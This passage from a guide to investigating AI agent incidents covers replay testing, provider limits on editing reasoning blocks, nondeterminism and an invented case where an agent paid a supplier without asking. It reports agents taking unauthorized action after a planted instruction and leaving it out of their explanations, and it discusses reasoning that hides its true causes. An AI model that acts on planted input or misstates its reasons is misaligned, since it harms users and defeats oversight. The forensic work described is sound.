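Longer replays are harder to interpret. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that makes the agent repeat one decision and then continue to the end. This also repeats every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which repeating the decision still changes the result by more than chance. For an agent that issues an improper refund, this may be the step where it decided to refund, rather than the later step where it called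 the refund tool.

Several causes can also work together. If harm requires two errors, correcting either one prevents it, so a simple test gives each full responsibility. Shah's software divides responsibility by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example where two steps had to fail for harm to occur, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. Shah tested the method on artificial examples with known answers, so its accuracy on real incidents remains uncertain.

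Investigators can also miss a cause when two items contain the same instruction, because removing only one may change nothing even though the agent acted on the instruction. They should search for copies and remove them together. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) covers methods that replace or neutralize an event as well as methods that delete it.

### When the provider blocks edits

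Anthropic now restricts this kind of experiment on its newest models. Its API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the harness sends back on later calls. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks whether the system prompt, tools or messages before a block have changed. If they have, it returns an error unless the developer chooses to drop the affected blocks. The check applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models. Anthropic introduced it because people were editing conversations to extract hidden reasoning and train other models on it.

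Investigators can still edit the context if they drop the blocks, but they should drop the same blocks from the unedited runs. Otherwise, the two groups would differ in their reasoning as well as in the item being tested. Even then, neither group exactly matches the original call.

Adding the restored instruction as the newest message would avoid the error. But a reminder just before the payment may affect the model more than an old instruction in a summary, so this would be a different test.

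Old reasoning can also repeat an item that investigators have removed. Anthropic tells developers who delete a secret from a conversation to remove every thinking block after the secret's first appearance, and the same precaution makes sense in a removal test. Thinking blocks from several models work only in the account that created them or a linked one. In any other account, such as an outside investigator's, the API drops them without an error, so the affected company should run the replay from its own account.

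### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A model normally chooses each token partly at random. Even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely token, its output can vary because rounding depends on how many requests the server is handling. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the source of the earlier example, researchers asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

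When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with this software and 26 seconds without it.

Two widely used open-source programs for running models have since adopted this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced it for SGLang, and vLLM's *batch invariance* describes support on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. Speed remained a problem, and in January 2026 *LLM-42* reported that such modes were used mostly for debugging and verification.

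*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) largely removed that slowdown in tests. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes. Changing only the server's load also altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems in normal operation.

These fixes help investigators who run an open-weight model themselves. With a closed model, they depend on the provider, which may not let them set the temperature. Anthropic, for example, rejects any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

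Investigators should replay the context with the original settings and measure how often the action occurs. Making every run give the same output is less useful for finding a cause, because it shows only what happens with that exact wording, and an irrelevant change might reverse the result.

A replay can be uninformative if it is run too few times. In earlier experiments, Yun and colleagues removed an input that might have caused a harmful action. The action didn't occur in two unchanged runs or in two runs without the input, so the test couldn't show whether the input mattered. If an action occurs in only 1% of runs, investigators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

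### The payment case

Investigators replay call 34 of the invented payment case 50 times using the rebuilt context, then another 50 times with the user's instruction restored to the summary. The payment tool records each request without sending money.

| Context for call 34 | Paid without asking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As rebuilt, without the instruction | 31 of 50 (62%) | 48–74% |
| With the instruction restored | 2 of 50 (4%) | 1–13% |

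The intervals, calculated with the Wilson method that Shah also uses, show the range of underlying rates that fit the counts reasonably well. The intervals are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Losing the instruction made an unapproved payment much more likely.

Judging by these counts, the agent would probably have asked before making the original payment if the instruction had survived. If the measured rates are accurate, restoring the instruction would have prevented at least (62 − 4) / 62, or about 94%, of the unapproved payments. With the least favorable ends of both intervals, the figure is still above 70%.

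The agent didn't pay in 19 of the 50 runs without the instruction, so losing the instruction didn't make the payment inevitable. It also paid twice with the instruction present, so the instruction wouldn't have been a complete safeguard. To check that the content of the instruction made the difference, rather than the extra text, investigators could replace it with an unrelated sentence of similar length. To check whether the agent took the account number from the summary, they could change the number there and see whether the agent pays the new account.

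None of this is possible if the provider has retired the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that requests to Claude Opus 4.1 have failed since August 5, 2026, though researchers can apply for continued access. Running the test on a successor would show only how the successor behaves. It might ask every time, even without the instruction, while the retired model usually paid. The same problem arises if the provider has silently updated the model.

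Without the original model, investigators can still establish what was in the context and which values match. Published experiments make it plausible that the lost instruction mattered, but they can't show how much it affected this agent.

### The agent's own explanation

When investigators ask an agent why it acted, they make a new model call with a different context. The model can read the transcript and produce a plausible reason, much as an outsider would. The question can also supply the answer, as may have happened when Yue questioned her agent.

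An explanation written before the action is better evidence, but it may leave out the item that mattered. Yun and colleagues report four runs in which an agent took unauthorized action after receiving a planted instruction. The agent never cited the planted input as a basis for its first unauthorized action, although it had cited that input earlier in two of the runs. All four runs involved the same model and task, so they show only that such omissions happen. The agents' explanations also didn't help the readers find values. When Yun and colleagues added them to the tool logs, Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

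Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, has similar weaknesses. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that this reasoning is trustworthy only if the conclusion depends on it and it discloses all the critical causes. It can be persuasive without meeting either condition. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. The paper also notes that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, though still far from perfect.

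There is a case for taking the reasoning seriously. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls it a promising but fragile way to detect intent to misbehave. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment harder.

But this advantage may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found in November that some training methods can increase this control, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening,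 some faster than expected.

Investigators may not have the reasoning at all. Some of Anthropic's settings return an empty reasoning field, or only short progress updates.

Any explanation that does survive is most useful as a hypothesis to test by replay. *Position* (2026) describes testing a model's reasoning by changing the factor cited as decisive. If the payment agent's reasoning gave the overdue invoice as the reason for paying, investigators could change the due date so that the invoice was no longer overdue. If the agent still paid just as often, the date was probably not decisive.

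Asking another model to read the transcript and name the step at fault is a poor substitute for testing. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task. Newer models may do better, but their answers would still need to be tested.

### Wording the findings

A report can prevent much confusion by labeling each finding as recorded, derived, inferred or unknown. A recorded finding appears in a preserved record. A derived finding follows from records by a rule others can repeat, such as comparing two timestamps. An inferred finding is the best explanation of the evidence, and an unknown one is a question the evidence can't settle.

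In the payment case, the labels would be:

| Finding | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid 18,400 euros to the new account on call 34 | Recorded | Tool call and bank record |
| The summary contained the new account number | Recorded | Saved summary |
| The supplier's page showed that number at 14:05 | Derived | Edit log and time of the agent's visit |
| The user's instruction was absent from call 34 | Derived | Rebuilt context, checked against the token count |
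| The agent took the account number from the summary | Inferred | Matching numbers, with a chance match very unlikely |
| The agent would probably have asked first if the instruction had survived | Inferred | Replay: 31 of 50 runs against 2 of 50 |
| Why the summary omitted the instruction | Unknown | No test of the summarizing call |
| Who changed the supplier's page | Unknown | The login may not identify the person |

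The labels describe how investigators reached a finding, not how certain it is. A recorded finding from a log that anyone could edit may be weaker than an inference from 100 replays, so reports should also give a level of confidence. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial adviser, the investigators grade the report's claims from high to low confidence according to what they could access.

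The report's wording should match the evidence, as in "The instruction was absent from the input on call 34. In replay, restoring it reduced unapproved payments from 31 of 50 runs to 2 of 50." Writing "The agent ignored the user's instruction" would be wrong, because the instruction wasn't in the model's input. If the provider had retired the model before the replay, the report would have to list the effect of the missing instruction as unknown, or at most as a weak inference from published experiments.
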